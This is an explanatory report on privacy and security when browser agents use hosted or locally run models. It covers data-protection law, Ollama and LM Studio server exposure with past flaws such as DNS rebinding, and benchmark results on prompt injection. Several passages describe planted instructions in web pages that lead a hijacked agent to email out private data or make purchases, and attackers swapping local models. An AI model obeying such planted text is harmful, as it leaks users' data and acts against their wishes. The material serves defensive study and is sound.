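Customers make mistakes too. Anthropic enables zero data retention separately for each organisation, so a company that opens a second one for a new browser agent doesn't have it there until Anthropic's account team turns it on. A developer using Google's models can have an approved project but forget to disable conversation storage. Outsiders usually can't check whether the provider has made a mistake, such as failing to delete a page on time.

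### Controllers and processors under the GDPR

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf under a contract. Providers generally act as controllers under their consumer terms and as processors under their business terms.

Suppose a receptionist at a hotel in Lyon asks a browser agent to sort the hotel's booking emails. The hotel is the controller of its guests' data. Anthropic states that it is the processor if the harness uses the Claude API. If the harness reaches Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon is the processor. The hotel needs a contract with whichever company is the processor, and must ensure that the agent collects only the data needed for the job.

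If the receptionist instead uses a personal Gemini account with Keep Activity on, Google may also use the emails to improve its products, which would make it a controller for that use. The hotel would then need a legal basis for passing its guests' data to another controller. The hotel's managers may not know that this happened.

The GDPR doesn't apply to what people do purely for personal purposes, so the user comparing laptops has no such duties, but it still applies to the provider. Google relies on its legitimate interests as the legal basis for using Gemini chats to improve its models, which requires it to weigh those interests against the rights of the people whose data the chats contain.

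In January 2026, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published an early assessment of agentic AI, which analyses emerging risks and is not formal guidance. The ICO regards organisations as responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they use. It also identifies unclear controller and processor roles as a risk when several companies supply parts of an agent. The hotel's problem becomes harder if its harness also uses a vendor's server and a router.

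### Transfers abroad

The GDPR also restricts sending personal data outside the European Economic Area. Either the European Commission must have decided that the destination protects data adequately, or the sender must use another safeguard, such as standard contract clauses approved by the Commission.

In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, concluded that the model provider DeepSeek was unlawfully transferring German users' data to China. She reported its app to Apple and Google so that they could decide whether to remove it from their stores. The pages that an agent sends to DeepSeek's own service may contain far more personal data than a typed question.

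### US health data

HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law, requires a clinic to have a business associate agreement with an outside company that handles its patients' records. This contract commits the company to protecting the records.

Suppose a clinic with such an agreement builds an agent to copy appointment details from a patient portal. Anthropic's agreement can cover its computer use tool, which operates a computer through screenshots, but not its browser use tool, though either could do the job. The API normally rejects features outside the agreement, but it accepts requests that include the browser use tool, so the clinic could send patient data without coverage and receive no error. Zero data retention would not fix this, because the browser use tool is eligible for it but still not covered for health data.

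The agreement also doesn't cover Claude in Chrome, even if an administrator turns it on. An agreement can cover OpenAI's web search tool only if the tool uses stored pages without live internet access and the customer has zero data retention.

HIPAA applies to clinics, insurers and the companies that work for them. A patient who opens a clinic's portal with a personal browser agent has no HIPAA agreement with the model provider, so HIPAA generally doesn't protect the copy of the page that the agent sends.

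### Professional confidentiality

Lawyers, doctors and some other professionals have duties of confidentiality that go beyond data protection law. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, lawyers should get a client's informed consent before entering information about the client's case into a generative AI tool that learns from its inputs. A general clause in the contract with the client isn't enough.

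A lawyer might ask a browser agent to find a hearing date in their webmail. The lawyer types nothing confidential, but the agent captures the inbox, including subject lines from several clients. If the account allows training, the lawyer has probably entered client information into a tool that can train on it, without the clients' consent. A business contract that rules out training removes that problem, but the lawyer still has to understand who can read the content and for how long. Anthropic advises against using Claude in Chrome to handle legal documents.

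### People who never accepted the terms

Clients whose emails an agent reads in a lawyer's inbox have no contract with the model provider, and neither do the people whose messages, reviews or shared notes an ordinary user's agent reads. Whether the provider may train on what these people wrote depends on the account holder's settings. If a Gemini user leaves Keep Activity on, a friend's email that Gemini opens can become part of the activity that Google uses to improve its services.

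Google acknowledges that Gemini processes other people's data, for example when a user asks for a summary of an email from a named contact, and cites legitimate interests as its legal basis. Anthropic has a separate Non-User Privacy Policy. People may have the right to object to this processing under laws such as the GDPR, and Google accepts objections through its help centre. But to object, the contact would have to know that an agent had read the email, and they would not normally be told.

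Anthropic also advises users not to use Claude in Chrome on sites that contain other people's personal information. Taken literally, this advice rules out webmail, shared documents and most social networks, which are among the places people would most like an agent's help.

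## What stays on the machine when the model runs under Ollama or LM Studio?

A user can avoid most of these terms by running the model on their own computer with a program such as Ollama or LM Studio. The pages the agent captures then go to that program instead of a company's servers. However, both programs now also sell access to cloud models, and the browser and the harness still use the internet.

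### Two programs that serve models locally

Both programs download open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can copy, and run them on the user's processor or graphics card. Each also includes a server that answers requests from other software. A harness can send this server the same kind of request it would send to a hosted model.

According to Ollama's *FAQ*, its server listens by default at 127.0.0.1, port 11434. A computer uses the address 127.0.0.1, also called localhost, to refer to itself, so a request sent there doesn't go out onto a network. The port number identifies the program that should receive the request. LM Studio, a desktop app from Element Labs, has its own chat window and a server, which runs at localhost, port 1234, according to a guide from NVIDIA. LM Studio's server accepts requests in the format of OpenAI's API, so a developer can often switch a harness from OpenAI's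 models to a local one by changing the address and the model's name.

Ollama's privacy policy (March 2026) states that the company doesn't collect, store, transmit or have access to prompts and responses that users process locally. LM Studio (2026) makes a similar promise about messages, chat histories and documents in a policy it last updated on 19 October. LM Studio's *Offline Operation* adds that the chat window and the server work without an internet connection once the user downloads a model.

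### The laptop job with a local model

Suppose the user in the laptop example connects the browser-use library to Ollama and picks a model they have already downloaded. The job runs as it would with a hosted model, except that the harness sends each request to port 11434 with the model's name. Ollama loads the model into memory if it isn't already there and returns the next action, which the harness carries out in the browser.

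Only the browser's traffic with the shop needs the internet. The user's name, card digits and other notes still go into the context, but the context stays on the computer, so no model provider can train on them, show them to a reviewer or keep them under a court order.

The other recipients remain.

| Recipient | What it can still receive |
|---|---|
| The three shops | Searches, clicks, cookies and the user's internet address, as from any visitor |
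| Analytics and advertising companies with code on the shops' pages | Whatever they normally collect from visitors |
| The company behind the notes app | The finished comparison, as well as the notes it already stores |
| A search engine | The search terms, if the agent looks for shops that way |
| The harness's developer | Telemetry about the job, unless the user turns it off |
| Makers of browser extensions | Anything that an extension with access to the pages sends them |
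| Ollama or LM Studio | The user's internet address, the app's version and details of model downloads |

The last row covers traffic that both companies disclose. Ollama may count requests and collect information about the device, but not the text of local prompts. LM Studio receives the app version, operating system and IP address when the app checks for updates, and search terms when the user looks for a model. The company says it anonymises the search terms and that the app has no telemetry.

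When the model runs locally, the provider no longer receives the data, but a planted instruction can still make the agent send data out through the browser. If the local model follows the instruction in the review, the agent can open the user's webmail and send a message out by any route available to a hijacked agent. Ollama never contacts the attacker in this attack, so its promise about prompts remains true even though the user's email is stolen.

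The user may also give up some protection, because a harness connected to Ollama has nothing like Chrome's action critic or Perplexity's page classifier unless its developer or the user adds one.

### Cloud models at the local address

A harness can send every request to localhost and still use a hosted model. Ollama began offering cloud models in September 2025, and its *Cloud models* (2025) explains that users can list, run, download and copy them with the same commands as other models. Datawookie's blog post *Ollama Cloud* (2026) gives an example of a request to port 11434 for a model called gpt-oss:120b-cloud. The request needs no password because the local server has already signed in to the user's Ollama account. It differs from a request for a local model only in the model's name.

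In the laptop job, changing one word in the harness's settings would send the shop pages, the card digits and the notes to Ollama's servers, even though the address in the settings would still be localhost. The word "cloud" in the model's name is a clue, but Ollama's copy command can give the model a second name without it.

Context limits give users a reason to switch from local models to cloud models. Ollama's FAQ gives 4,096 tokens as the default limit on a model's context. The accessibility trees that Enomoto and colleagues tested averaged more than that, so many single pages exceed the default. Users can raise the limit, but a longer context needs more memory. In *Web search*, Ollama recommends about 32,000 tokens or more for agents that search the web, and says that its cloud models run with their full context. In the earlier ten-step example, a harness that keeps every page would pass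 32,000 tokens at step 6.

Ollama's FAQ says that the company doesn't store or log the content of cloud requests and never trains on it. The privacy policy is a little weaker, saying that Ollama doesn't store the content "beyond the time required to fulfill the request" and has technical measures "designed to minimize retention". It also lists "model inference providers" among the third parties that help run the service, so another company may process the user's pages. These terms are better than those of many consumer accounts, but the user again has to trust what a company says it does with the data.

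Ollama's *Cloud* page points people who want only local models to a setting that turns off the cloud features. The setting also turns off Ollama's web search. The user sets the variable OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD to 1, or adds an equivalent line to a configuration file, and restarts Ollama. The log should then contain "Ollama cloud disabled: true".

LM Studio sells cloud models and web search as paid features, and promises that requests reach its cloud services only if the user has bought these features and chooses to use them. Its privacy policy says that everyone who processes the requests works under zero data retention or "substantially equivalent terms", but doesn't name the companies involved. In July 2026, LM Studio also released Bionic, a separate app with an agent for coding and documents. For each task, users can choose a local model, a model on another of their devices or one in LM Studio's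 cloud, so someone who started with a local model for privacy could move a later task to the cloud from a menu.

### Search, linked devices and the harness's other models

Ollama's web search takes a query and returns the titles, addresses and extracts of matching pages. A related feature takes a page's address and returns its text and links. Both run on Ollama's servers and require an account, even if the model is local. If the agent looked for laptop shops this way, Ollama would receive the query and the address of each page the agent asked it to fetch. The model can draw on everything in its context when it writes a query, so a query could contain more than the laptop's name.

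OpenClaw, an agent harness, can run its searches through the user's local copy of Ollama, and its instructions include signing in to Ollama first. According to Ollama's authentication page, that sign-in also gives the local server access to cloud models. A user who signed in only for searches could therefore more easily choose a cloud model by accident.

LM Studio's LM Link feature connects a user's computers so that one can use models on another. According to LM Studio's *Frequently Asked Questions* on LM Link, any tool already connected to the local server can also use the remote models. A harness that calls port 1234 on a laptop may therefore be sending pages to a bigger machine elsewhere. LM Link encrypts the connection end to end, and if both machines belong to the user, no outside company reads the pages. But NVIDIA's guide describes a free preview for up to two users with five devices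 each, so the model may be on the other person's computer, which would then process the pages.

The harness can also send pages out itself. If it uses a local model to choose actions but a hosted one to extract content, the hosted model's provider still receives the pages, although the user may think of the whole agent as local. A harness could also fall back on a hosted model when the local one fails or takes too long. It would then be most likely to send out the longest pages, such as a full inbox, because those are the hardest for a small model on a home computer.

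LM Studio keeps chat histories on the device, and a harness may save its own log of each job. If the user's backup software copies those folders to an online account, the backup company receives them. To keep the company from reading them, the user would have to exclude the folders from the backup or encrypt them first.

### The local server as a target

Unlike hosted model providers, the Ollama and LM Studio servers don't require an API key by default, so any program that can reach the port can use the model.

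| | Ollama | LM Studio |
|---|---|---|
| Who can connect by default | Programs on the same computer | Programs on the same computer |
| Login | None for the local server | Off by default; the user can require a token from version 0.4.0 |
| Requests from web pages | Accepted only from pages the computer itself serves, unless the user adds other origins | Cross-origin access off unless the user turns it on |
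| How the user opens it to a network | The OLLAMA_HOST setting | The "Serve on Local Network" switch or a start-up option |

The LM Studio entries come from LM Studio's *Authentication* page and its documentation for the command that starts the server. Ollama starts automatically when the user logs in to Windows or macOS, unless they turn this off, so its server may be running even when no agent is running.

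A script on a web page runs in the user's browser, on the same computer as the Ollama server, so it can try to send requests to the server's port, 11434. The same-origin policy puts few limits on sending requests. Ollama therefore checks the origin of requests that come from a browser. Users can add to the origins it accepts with the OLLAMA_ORIGINS setting.

Some browser agents need this setting because their harness is a browser extension, which has its own origin. According to Ollama's FAQ, users can allow every extension in Chrome, Firefox and Safari, or list specific ones. Listing specific extensions is safer, because allowing all of them would let a coupon-finding extension use the model as freely as the agent does.

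ONLYOFFICE's *Configuring Ollama with CORS*, a guide to connecting an office suite to Ollama, goes much further. It shows how to accept requests from every website and listen on all of the computer's network addresses. It warns that this exposes the server to the entire network and needs additional security measures. A user who copied the settings and ignored the warning would let any site they visit send requests to the model.

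A site that got in this way couldn't ask the model for pages the agent had read earlier, because the model retains nothing between requests. But Ollama's server also accepts commands to download, copy and delete models. An attacker could replace the model the agent uses with another of the same name, perhaps one trained to follow the attacker's instructions. If the user had signed in to Ollama, the attacker could also use cloud models at the user's expense.

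People also open the server to their home or office network, for example to run a model on a powerful machine and use it from weaker ones, a use mentioned in LM Studio's *Serve on Local Network*. Anyone on the same network can then reach the server unless the user has turned on the token requirement, a separate switch in LM Studio's *Server Settings*. The pages also cross the network unencrypted if the harness uses an ordinary HTTP address, so LM Link is a better choice for a machine in another room or building.

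Tunnelling services such as ngrok and Cloudflare Tunnel can give a local server a public address, and Ollama's FAQ includes commands for both. Anyone who finds the address can use the server unless the user adds a login to the tunnel.

### Exposed servers and past flaws

In September 2025, Cisco reported more than 1,100 Ollama servers open to the internet, which it found with Shodan, a search engine for connected devices. In January 2026, SentinelLABS and Censys reported about 175,000 in 130 countries, though this is the total they observed over 293 days, not the number open at any one time. Neither figure includes servers that listen only on localhost. In *Ollama API Accessed from External Network*, a rule that security teams can use to detect outside connections to Ollama, Elastic lists model theft and prompt injection among the risks of exposing a server with no login.

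Running Ollama on localhost has not always kept attackers out. In April 2024, the security company NCC Group disclosed a flaw, CVE-2024-28224, that let a web page take over an Ollama server through DNS rebinding. The user visits a page on the attacker's domain, and the attacker then changes the domain's DNS record to point to 127.0.0.1, the user's own computer. The page's next request to its own domain goes there instead. The browser identifies an origin by its name, which hasn't changed, so it lets the page read the reply. An attacker could then send prompts to the model or delete it.

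Ollama fixed the flaw in version 0.1.29. According to ObjectGraph, a developer blog, Ollama now checks the name each request is addressed to and refuses any request whose name it doesn't consider local. It makes this check only while it listens on localhost alone, so opening Ollama to the home network also removes a defence against malicious web pages. The tunnel commands in Ollama's FAQ get past the check by rewriting the name on each request to "localhost".

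A more serious flaw, CVE-2024-37032, could give an attacker control of the computer. The security company Wiz reported it to Ollama in May 2024, Ollama fixed it a few days later in version 0.1.34, and Wiz published the details in June. An attacker who could reach the server could make it download a model from a registry they controlled. One field in the model's description was meant to hold a file's fingerprint, but the attacker could put a file path there, and Ollama would write the file to that location.

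Both flaws are old and recent versions include the fixes, but users have to keep installing updates to get fixes for later flaws. On macOS and Windows, Ollama downloads updates automatically and applies them when the user restarts it. On Linux, the user has to run the installation script again. A user who blocks all of Ollama's internet traffic for privacy also blocks the updates, but can still get them by letting it connect occasionally when no agent is running.

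### Checking that nothing leaves

Ollama publishes its server's source code, which gives users one way to check its privacy promises. LM Studio doesn't publish its app's code. Its terms of service (version of 23 August 2026) describe the code as a trade secret and forbid reverse engineering except where the law allows it. LM Studio also limits its total liability to $50, so a user whose pages leaked could claim little under the contract. Users can test either program's behaviour without the code.

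The simplest way to check that a downloaded model runs on the user's computer is to turn off Wi-Fi, unplug any network cable and send the server a request that includes the saved text of a web page. If the model answers, it is running on that computer. Disconnecting only the router's internet line is not enough, because a model on a linked machine in the same house might still answer. The harness can be tested the same way. If it reports an error when it should extract the page's content, it may be using a hosted model for that step.

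This shows where the model runs, but not what the programs send once they are back online. To check that, the user can watch outgoing connections during a real job with a network monitor that lists them by program. The browser should connect to the shops, the notes app and the other companies whose content those pages load. The harness should connect to localhost and to the browser it controls. Ollama or LM Studio should send nothing out except an occasional update check. The model server needs watching as well as the harness, because with a cloud model the harness connects only to localhost and Ollama makes the outside connection.

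Most of this traffic is encrypted, so the monitor shows its destination and size but not its content. Size can still help distinguish model requests from an update check, which is far smaller. The requests in the ten-step example, with only the current page in each, total 79,000 tokens, or roughly 300 kilobytes of English text before compression. To read the content, someone can place a decrypting program between the software and the internet, as Vekaria and colleagues did with the Chrome assistants, although some apps won't connect through one.

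A firewall can prevent a leak, whereas monitoring reveals one only after it has happened. For the laptop job, the user could run the harness and a separate browser in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own network rules) and allow connections only to the three shops, the notes app and the model server. The model server would need no outside access during the job. Because it would be outside the virtual machine, the user would have to let the virtual machine connect to it without opening it to the rest of the network.

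These rules would block telemetry, hosted fallbacks and cloud models, regardless of each program's settings. The list of allowed hosts will probably need additions, since shops often load pictures and scripts from other companies' servers, and each added host is another place that data can go. The rules would also block a hijacked agent from opening the webmail or the attacker's site, even through a link or a search result. They would not stop it from posting private data on a shop's site, because the shop has to be on the list.

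## How well do local models operate a browser, and do they resist planted instructions?

In their developers' own tests, small models built to operate browsers now score close to some hosted models. Independent tests are fewer and less favourable. In one direct comparison, planted instructions succeeded far more often against a model that fits on a workstation than against a current hosted one.

### Memory

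A computer runs a model at a useful speed only if the parameters fit in fast memory, which usually means the memory on its graphics card. Developers commonly publish parameters as 16-bit numbers of two bytes each, so a model with 30 billion parameters needs 60 GB, more than most desktop graphics cards have. Quantisation shrinks a model by rounding its parameters to numbers that take fewer bits. At 4 bits, each parameter takes half a byte:

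- 20 billion parameters × 0.5 bytes = 10 GB
- 30 billion parameters × 0.5 bytes = 15 GB

Real files are somewhat larger, because they also store the scales needed to undo the rounding and often keep some parameters at higher precision.

Rounding can make a model less accurate. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran an 8-bit version of a large open-weight model. CAISI reproduced the developer's scores on a science test and a mathematics test, partly to check that the rounding had done little damage. The result is reassuring about 8-bit rounding, but a 4-bit copy loses more accuracy, and neither test involved a browser.

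The context needs memory too. For each token, the model stores two sets of numbers in every layer so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text each time it writes a token. In a hypothetical 30-billion-parameter model with 64 layers, 1,024 numbers in each set and two bytes per number, each token takes 2 × 64 × 1,024 × 2 = 262,144 bytes, or about 0.26 MB. The table adds the memory for the context to the 15 GB for the parameters, using page sizes from earlier examples.

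| Content of the request | Tokens | Memory for the context | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama's default limit | 4,096 | 1.1 GB | 16.1 GB |
| Step 10 of the ten-step job, current page only | 8,800 | 2.3 GB | 17.3 GB |
| Ollama's recommendation for agents that search the web | 32,000 | 8.4 GB | 23.4 GB |
| Step 10 of the ten-step job, all pages so far | 53,800 | 14.1 GB | 29.1 GB |
| Average WorkArena step with the page as HTML | 56,653 | 14.9 GB | 29.9 GB |

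A 24 GB graphics card could barely hold the third row and couldn't hold the last two. Many newer models store less per token, and software can quantise the stored numbers, so a real model may need much less memory than this one. Even so, a harness that sends HTML can double the memory a local model needs.

### Pages longer than the context

When a request to the model exceeds its context limit, the software must reject it or cut something. If it cuts the end of the page, the agent may miss the laptop's price. If it cuts the oldest text, the agent may lose the user's task or the standing instruction to treat page text as untrusted. A harness can instead read the page in chunks, as AgentScope does, but each chunk takes another request to the model.

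The context limit may also be lower than the user thinks. Grida's *Local Models (Ollama)*, the documentation for a desktop app with an AI agent, warns that long sessions can stop or degrade when the app assumes a larger context than the local server provides. Its example uses an override to lower a model's listed context from 262,144 tokens to 32,768. The hypothetical model above would need another 69 GB to fill the larger context.

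### Speed

A local model runs on the user's own processors instead of a data centre's, so its speed depends on them. Suppose a computer reads 500 tokens a second and writes 20, and the model writes 200 tokens at each step. If the harness sends only the current page, the model reads 79,000 tokens over the ten-step job, which takes 158 seconds. Writing adds 100 seconds, bringing the total to just over four minutes. If the harness sends all the pages visited so far at each step, the model reads 304,000 tokens and the job takes almost 12 minutes. A server can avoid much of that reading by reusing its stored results for the unchanged beginning of each request.

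Some models are designed to generate text faster. Qwen3 30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. It does less computation per token than an ordinary model of its size, but all its parameters still take up memory.

Smaller models are faster, but Grida warns that they handle agent tasks worse. It recommends models of about 30 billion parameters or more, because small ones often struggle with tool calls, the structured commands a model outputs to make a harness act. Training a small model specifically for browsing can make up some of the difference.

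### Small models trained for browsing

In November 2025, Microsoft introduced Fara-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that operates a browser from screenshots. *Fara-7B* (2025) reports that it completed 38% of tasks on WebTailBench, a benchmark Microsoft built, compared with 19.5% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, another small model for operating computers.

Its successor, Fara1.5, came out in June 2026 in three sizes. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe training it to copy successful runs by an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Some runs took place on live websites, and others on replicas of services such as email and calendars, where the agent could send messages without affecting anyone.

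To keep its context short, Fara1.5 includes all of its earlier thoughts and actions in each request but only the three latest screenshots, which the team found gave the best balance between task success and token use. It can also save facts for later, such as a price from a previous shop, so it could do the laptop comparison without keeping every shop's page in context.

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. WebVoyager uses popular live websites, and Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 popular sites. WebTailBench v1.5 covers types of tasks that the other two underrepresent, and its column counts only correct final results. The memory figures are calculated for 4-bit parameters and exclude the context.

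| Model | Memory for parameters | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | WebTailBench v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 3.5 GB | 73.5 | 34.1 | 24.1 |
| Fara1.5-4B | 2 GB | 80.8 | 57.3 | 27.4 |
| Fara1.5-9B | 4.5 GB | 86.6 | 63.4 | 32.3 |
| Fara1.5-27B | 13.5 GB | 89.3 | 72.3 | 40.2 |
| OpenAI Operator | Hosted | 87.0 | 58.3 | Not reported |
| GPT-5 | Hosted | 90.6 | 57.7 | 45.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | Hosted | 93.4 | 83.4 | 57.4 |

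Fara1.5-27B beat GPT-5 by almost 15 points on Online-Mind2Web, but GPT-5 did better on WebTailBench. GPT-5.4 scored highest on Online-Mind2Web, WebVoyager and WebTailBench, beating Fara1.5-27B by 4 points on WebVoyager and 17 on WebTailBench. The small models were better at taking the right steps than at completing tasks. Fara1.5-9B took the right intermediate steps on 64.5% of WebTailBench tasks but reached the correct result on only 32.3%.

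The models did not all use the same harness. Fara1.5 received screenshots and a shortened page address, while GPT-5 received screenshots with marks based on the accessibility tree. The figures for Operator came from published results rather than Microsoft's own runs.

*UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes similar progress on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop and web applications. UI-Venus-2 scored 70.8% with 9 billion parameters and 80.5% with 27 billion. Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-27B, general-purpose models of the same sizes, scored 41.8% and 62.0%. The larger UI-Venus-2 also scored higher than GPT-5.5 (78.7%) and close to Claude Opus 4.8 (83.4%), both hosted models, but the developers took the hosted models' scores from another paper.

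### How far to trust the scores

Developers produced all of these figures for their own models, and small changes in method can change a score a lot. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) revised WebVoyager's tasks and set common rules for running and marking them. Operator completed 68.6% of tasks under those rules, compared with the 87.0% that Microsoft's team listed. Scores for the small models might also fall under the same rules. Human reviewers of the results for *Fara-7B* gave every model a lower WebVoyager score than the automatic judge had.

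Papers also use different numbers of WebVoyager tasks. The benchmark originally had 643, but *RMSWeb* (2026) used 588 after dropping outdated or unverifiable ones, and noted that Fara's developers used a subset of 595. A one-point difference between two papers' scores therefore means little.

Two comparisons tested models from different companies in the same harness. In the WorkArena tests by Enomoto and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b scored about 9 points lower than the hosted gpt-5.1 when both used the accessibility tree, and about 27 points lower when each model used the format it scored higher with.

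*Odysseys* (2026) tested models on long tasks that span several live websites, as the laptop job does. Every model had the same software and up to 100 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored highest. The open-weight models scored far lower, and the best of them was Qwen-3.5-9B. The study came out in April, before Fara1.5 and UI-Venus-2, so it doesn't show how those models would do on long tasks.

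### Recognising planted instructions

Chen and colleagues used BrowseSafe++, the collection of attacked and clean web pages, to test three open-weight models that can run on a desktop. They asked each model whether a given page contained an injection. The table shows the range of results across HTML, Markdown and the accessibility tree, with two of the cheaper hosted models for comparison. The share of attacks caught is calculated from the published accuracy and false-positive rates.

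| Model | F1 | Attacks caught | Harmless pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 70.11–72.19 | 62–74% | 14.84–34.95% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 61.61–68.96 | 65–82% | 41.60–56.56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.76–26.15 | 11–16% | 1.41–6.45% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (hosted) | 71.80–73.90 | 94–98% | 66.92–71.10% |
| GPT-5.4 nano (hosted) | 71.81–78.43 | 72–95% | 28.80–48.35% |

Half the test pages contained an attack, so a detector that flagged every page would have an F1 of 66.7. Qwen3 30B-A3B scored only slightly higher than this baseline on HTML and lower on Markdown. GPT-OSS 20B was more useful, but it would still raise about 30 to 70 false alarms a day on 200 harmless pages. Claude Haiku 4.5, a hosted model, flagged about two-thirds of harmless pages, so small hosted models can be poor detectors too.

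GPT-OSS 20B caught different attacks in different text formats, so counting an attack as caught if the model flagged it in any of the three formats raised the share caught from 73.70% to 87.68%. A local user pays no fee for the two extra checks, but they take time and create more chances for a false alarm.

Attacks were harder to detect in screenshots. Qwen3-VL 30B, an open-weight model that can read images, had an F1 score of 34.46, which works out to catching about 23% of attacks. GPT-5.4 nano did only slightly better, at 37.53. Users of agents that read only screenshots, such as Fara1.5, therefore can't expect a general-purpose model of this size to check each image reliably.

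Llama 3.1 8B rarely raised false alarms because it rarely flagged anything. When Chen and colleagues also gave it the user's task on the same pages, it both failed to flag the injection and followed it on 18.95% of them. Having each model check the page first could have stopped many of the attacks that other models followed, but not these.

### A local and a hosted model under the same attacks

In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) used the AgentDojo benchmark to attack a workstation-size model, Qwen3.6-35B, and a current hosted model, Claude Haiku 5.5. At 4 bits, Qwen3.6-35B's parameters would take about 17.5 GB.

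A fixed attack succeeded in 10.4% of scenarios against Qwen and 4.1% against Haiku. The best adaptive attacker raised the rate to 84.1% against Qwen, with up to 41 attempts per scenario. No attacker exceeded 6.2% against Haiku, even with more than 500 attempts. That 6.2% is six successes in 97 scenarios, whereas Qwen faced 949, but the gap between the models is far too large to be explained by Haiku's smaller sample.

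The most successful attacker against Qwen was a model trained in advance on a related benchmark and against other models. It succeeded in 42.6% of scenarios on its first attempt, so an attacker may not need to know which model a user runs or test on it beforehand. Anyone who does want to test can download an open-weight model and try as many planted instructions as they like, with no provider to notice or close their account.

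These conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the user's exact task and could see what the agent did after each failure. A stranger planting instructions in a laptop review would know much less. AgentDojo also tests tool use, not web browsing. Still, both models faced the same kind of attack, and only one resisted it.

A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent is too weak to finish the attacker's task, as when GPT-4o kept failing to complete a long form in the MUZZLE tests. Damianakis and Psounis estimated how well Qwen could complete the attacker's tasks by presenting them as the user's own requests. As small models get better at operating browsers, this weakness will prevent fewer attacks.

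### Government tests of open-weight models

CAISI, which is part of NIST, has tested larger open-weight models as agents. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) covers three DeepSeek models. Agents using R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents using the US frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

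The announcement is also promotional, quoting the US commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". Its comparison doesn't separate open models from closed ones, because one of the four US models evaluated was OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss.

GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did better. CAISI tried 31 public attacks, delivered through emails, calendar events and documents, and none hijacked it. CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US ones. The second test covered only one attacker goal and one delivery method, and CAISI says only that the model is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

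CAISI ran the open-weight models on its own servers without adding safeguards, as a user hosting them would receive them. It tested the closed models with their providers' filters on. The results therefore reflect what users of each kind of model would get, but they don't show how much of any difference comes from the models' training and how much from the providers' filters.

Other studies test open-weight models through the developers' own services. *On Task, Off Track* (2026), for example, used the official APIs for GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3. CAISI warns that results from such services may differ from its own, so a good score on a developer's API may not apply to a downloaded copy of the model.

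### Whether running locally makes a model weaker

Where a model runs doesn't decide how well it resists planted instructions, because the same parameters, given the same text and settings, should behave much the same on a desktop as in a data centre. Rewritten attacks succeeded on about 95% of BrowseSafe++ tasks against the open-weight models Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, and on about 93% against the two hosted Gemini models. The open-weight results don't describe desktop use, because both models are too large for a typical desktop. Kimi K2 has about 1 trillion parameters and DeepSeek V3.1 has 671 billion, so at 4 bits they would need roughly 500 GB and 335 GB of memory.

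*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, and a model's family and training method predicted its resistance better than its general ability did. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, which describes the same competition, also notes that more capable models weren't uniformly harder to hijack.

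Attacks that worked on the most robust models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, but attacks that worked on weak models rarely worked on robust ones. A user with a weaker local model may therefore be exposed to attacks developed against a hosted product.

Training a model to operate a browser doesn't necessarily teach it to resist injections. Only 0.1% of Fara1.5's training examples dealt with instruction following and safety, and the safety examples that Awadallah and colleagues describe taught it to decline impossible or harmful requests. The researchers also trained it to ask before irreversible actions such as purchases, unless the user has already given permission. Asking first could keep the model from following a planted instruction to click "Buy Now". But a fake message in a review, written to sound like the user giving permission, might lead it to buy without asking.

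Meta-SecAlign-70B is an open-weight model trained to resist prompt injection, but its parameters alone take about 35 GB at 4 bits. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, adaptive attackers succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 96% of the time.

### Replacing the provider's filters

A local user doesn't get the filters that a provider runs on its servers, but can run a detector on the same machine. BrowseSafe-Guard has 0.8 billion parameters, so a detector of its size needs about 1.6 GB of memory even at 16 bits per parameter. It reads text in short windows, so a long page doesn't overflow its context. Someone would have to publish or train such a detector and add it to the harness. Chen and colleagues built theirs from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small general-purpose model.

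An attacker who keeps rewriting the planted text will often get past a detector, whether it is local or hosted. The detector must also read the page in the form the agent receives. If a harness checks the HTML but sends Fara1.5 a screenshot, the detector can pass a page whose planted instruction is inside a picture. BrowseSafe-Guard has a separate version for screenshots, which had an F1 of 93.32 and wrongly flagged 6.08% of harmless pages.

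## When should data stay local, and what are the options in between?

A local model usually completes fewer browser tasks than the best hosted models, and planted instructions have fooled small models more often in tests, so a user needs a good reason to choose one. The usual reason is confidentiality, and the argument goes like this:

- The holder of some data may not disclose it to any third party.
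- A contract can limit what a model provider does with data, but the provider still receives it.
- Therefore, an agent that handles such data needs a model under the holder's control.

The conclusion follows only if letting a company receive data always counts as disclosing it. Under the laws that protect patient records and lawyers' files, it often doesn't, or the question is unsettled.

### Data that no third party may receive

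Even patient records don't always have to stay local. US law lets outside companies handle them under a business associate agreement, and that includes cloud services, according to the law firm Hunton's summary of federal guidance.

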